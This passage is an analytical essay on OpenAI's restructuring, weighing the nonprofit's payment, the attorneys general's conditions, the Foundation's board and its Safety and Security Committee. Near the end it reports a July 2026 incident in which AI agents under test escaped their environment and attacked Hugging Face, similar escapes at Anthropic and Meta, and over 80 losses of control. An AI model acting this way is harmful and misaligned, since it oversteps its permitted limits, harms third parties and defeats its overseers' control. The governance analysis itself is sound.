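Supporters can also cite the professionals who examined the terms. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board, which approved the deal unanimously, had independent financial advisers. Delaware had its own adviser, Moelis. Moelis's work is better evidence than the board's because the firm answered to an official whose job was to protect the charity. The California memorandum adds less because Bonta assumed the terms were fair.

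None of these parties has published a valuation that compares what the nonprofit gave up with what it received. The year-end figures in the tax filing cover only what it received. Not For Private Gain concluded that a full assessment was impossible without the profit caps and the full terms of the warrant, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The group thought the new stake and warrant were unlikely to match the expected value of the old rights, as measured by the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing this information. Until it does, there is good support for its claim that the Foundation is rich, but accepting that the Foundation was fairly paid largely requires trusting the advisers.

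### Musk's lawsuit

At the trial of his suit against OpenAI, Musk made the broader accusation that Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a for-profit giant. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes Altman testifying against this charge on 12 May 2026, in the trial's third week.

The trial was a poor test of whether the nonprofit was paid enough, because by then Musk could pursue only his own claims and not the nonprofit's. How far a verdict for OpenAI supports the restructuring therefore depends on its legal grounds. For example, a finding that Musk sued too late would defeat his claims without deciding whether anyone had wronged the nonprofit or whether 26% and a warrant were adequate payment.

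## The argument that the conditions strengthened nonprofit control and safety oversight

Jennings and Bonta, judging their own work, argue that the conditions they negotiated kept the nonprofit in charge and put safety first. The Delaware Department of Justice reported that Jennings was pleased OpenAI had accepted a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security". In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety, used charitable assets for their intended purpose and stayed in California.

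Two Delaware politicians praised the deal the same day. Senator Chris Coons said in a statement from his office that it would better protect Americans from the risks of AI. Governor Matt Meyer credited it with "critical safety guardrails" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). Their support adds little to the argument, because neither examined a particular condition and both were glad that OpenAI would stay a Delaware corporation.

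Concessions from opponents are stronger evidence for this argument than praise from supporters. In a statement for Not For Private Gain, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer and three co-writers called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though they still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups that had pressed Bonta to intervene. In July 2026, their article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) warned investors that the nonprofit had "almost complete control over the composition of the company's board". They meant this as a risk for shareholders, but in making the warning they conceded that the control is legally real.

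Supporters argue that the conditions strengthened oversight because a charity bound to the mission chooses the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when safety is at stake. A committee of the charity can also overrule the company on safety, and two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Nearly all of these conditions are gains over the first plan, but most of them preserve part of the control the nonprofit had under OpenAI's existing structure.

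| | Before the restructuring | First plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board managed it | Nonprofit had only a minority shareholder's power | Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
| Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the nonprofit's board | No safety role announced for the nonprofit | Committee of the Foundation's board, with a contractual right of approval |
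| Attorneys general | Oversaw the business through the nonprofit | Would have lost most oversight | Oversee the Foundation's use of its powers, with advance notice and regular meetings |

### The Class N shares

The Class N shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain explains that under the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

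Investors' power to remove directors weakens the Foundation's control less than it appears to. The Foundation held 26% of the ordinary shares at closing, so if each share carries one vote, removing a director against its wishes would have required about 90% of all other shares, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then have appointed the replacement, so investors could remove a director they found too devoted to the mission but could not install one of their own. The protection shrinks, however, if the Foundation sells shares to pay for grants. If it sold them all, it would still appoint the directors but would have no ordinary votes to defend them.

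A more serious objection is that the Foundation may give up its Class N shares, and with them its control of the company and its veto over changes such as a new mission or a sale. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General accepted that this decision belongs to the Foundation's board.

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially reduces the rights of the shares. The notice requirement does not explicitly cover a simple surrender of the shares, though that would presumably change who controls the company. Bonta can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, so to stop it he would have to persuade a court, probably by arguing that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

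Under the first plan, Bonta would not have had even these three weeks' notice. But a ban on giving up the shares would have protected the mission better, particularly once the company has public shareholders who might prefer a board they can choose.

### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI's certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, an exception to the usual balancing of interests. Not For Private Gain treats this as one of the most important improvements on the first plan. The exception is still narrower than the old rule, which put the mission ahead of profit in everything. The group regrets that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where mission and profit can conflict, such as lobbying.

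Much depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the company's articles do not define the term. The memorandum specifies only that it includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the term, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A decision to train a larger model, or to sell one to the military, might or might not count.

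The duty may also be easy to satisfy. It rules out taking a risk for the sake of the share price. But a director who shares OpenAI's view that growth serves the mission could consider only the mission and still rush to approve a risky release, sincerely believing that humanity needs OpenAI to win.

### The committee's power to stop a release

Most of the committee's authority predates the restructuring. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Its remit already covered model development and deployment. The memorandum keeps these powers and describes the committee's right of approval as "consistent with current practice".

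Before the restructuring, the board could have weakened its own committee without telling anyone. The attorneys general added obligations to someone outside OpenAI. The company and the Foundation must put the right of approval in a contract and give Bonta a copy, and the Foundation must warn him of any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee can also halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and its policies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If the committee distrusts the tests or has learned of a danger they do not cover, it can hold back a model that stays below every threshold. OpenAI states in the memorandum that the committee already had this authority, so the condition mainly prevents managers from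 claiming that good test results entitle them to release a model.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The best evidence against this is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. So the committee has had some practical effect. But the public does not know when these delays happened, how long they lasted or what prompted them, and the committee may have met no pushback because it asked for little.

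The chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. As chair, Kolter may observe the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they receive. The first plan included no similar arrangement. It was less necessary under the old structure, because the nonprofit's own board managed the business. The restructuring created a second board with duties to shareholders, and this condition ensures that the chair does not take on those duties.

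### Almost the same people on both boards

At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", LAist reported. The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and its board is unlikely to use that power against its own members. Not For Private Gain warned that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company.

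A single board ran all of OpenAI before the restructuring, so the overlap in people is not new. But that board answered to the mission alone, and most of its members now also owe duties to a company with shareholders. The attorneys general's remedy is annual training on how to keep the two roles apart, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Directors' business ties add to the problem. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that July, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

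The conditions forced one change, the appointment of Paul Christiano to the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation needed at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano seven weeks before that deadline. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

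California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director. Read strictly, this might have required a member of the Foundation's board to leave the company's board. Delaware's version doesn't include the word "current," and even OpenAI's critics count the condition as met. The Foundation credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance.

The condition was only that the appointee have no seat on the company's board, so Christiano's expertise makes him a better appointment than it required. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, and they can easily outvote him and Kolter on replacing the company's directors. The two have more influence on the committee, which has fewer members to persuade.

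### The critics' one-year report card

A group of critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* for the first anniversary of the deal. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The report card seems to come from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. It quotes as its own a letter sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition wrote to him that month asking him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

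The verdict on governance is fair, but the report card is wrong to say that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. The memorandum contains no explicit duty of that kind. Paragraph 13 instead requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the employees and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

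Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and rated the resources condition "potentially noncompliant". The company broke its promise if the Foundation asked for staff and was refused. If the Foundation never asked, the company kept its promise, but the Foundation left a valuable right unused. That would weaken the argument that the conditions strengthened oversight almost as much as a refusal would.

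Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial makes the second possibility more likely. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer is limited evidence because the question was about research, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

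Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain also assessed 20 of the commitments. It rated five as met and three as potentially broken. It only presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, including the one on the committee's contract, which OpenAI has not published. The attorneys general may know more from their regular meetings with OpenAI, but the public has to take much of the new oversight on trust.

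### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest case so far for the conditions came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

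The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, did not apply here because OpenAI was not releasing anything. But under the memorandum the committee can also review safety practices in "model development and deployment" and require "mitigation measures", including ones less drastic than halting a release. Testing an unreleased model is part of developing it, so on a natural reading the committee could have demanded tighter containment or closer monitoring. Whether it could have stopped a test outright is less clear. The board's September 2024 resolution and the committee's contract with the company are the documents most likely to settle this, but neither is public.

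The committee also needed to know that something was wrong. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but could not establish whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, the committee's authority over development was of little practical use. If somebody did, the committee either judged the risk acceptable or failed to get it fixed in time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation, which is a sensible job for it but comes after the harm.

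The incident counts against the claim that the conditions strengthened oversight. Safety was the area in which the nonprofit had kept the most authority, yet nine months after the restructuring the company lost control of its agents and did not notice for days. None of this shows that the old structure would have done better. The same committee, with the same chair, existed before the restructuring, and under the first plan the nonprofit might have had no say. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

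### The subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Both attorneys general then investigated OpenAI, whose restructuring they had allowed. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena. California Attorney General Bonta had also issued one, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

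On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A year earlier, he had said the concessions he had obtained would ensure that safety came first.

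Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against any AI developer. His opening account of the case does not mention the memorandum, and the claims do not depend on it. The lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that the conditions gave him new power over OpenAI. However, he does treat the charity as answerable for the company's conduct by naming the Foundation in the suit.

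Bonta's allegation that OpenAI thwarted his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages bears more directly on the conditions. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised to meet his office regularly and give it "timely information about its operations". The company could contest subpoenas and still hold those meetings, so it may not have breached the memorandum. But if the allegation is true, the meetings had not given Bonta the information he needed about the worst safety failure since the deal.

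OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point about the other labs. However, Bonta had agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring partly because the company promised that its directors would consider only the mission on safety matters, so he has reason to hold it to a higher standard.
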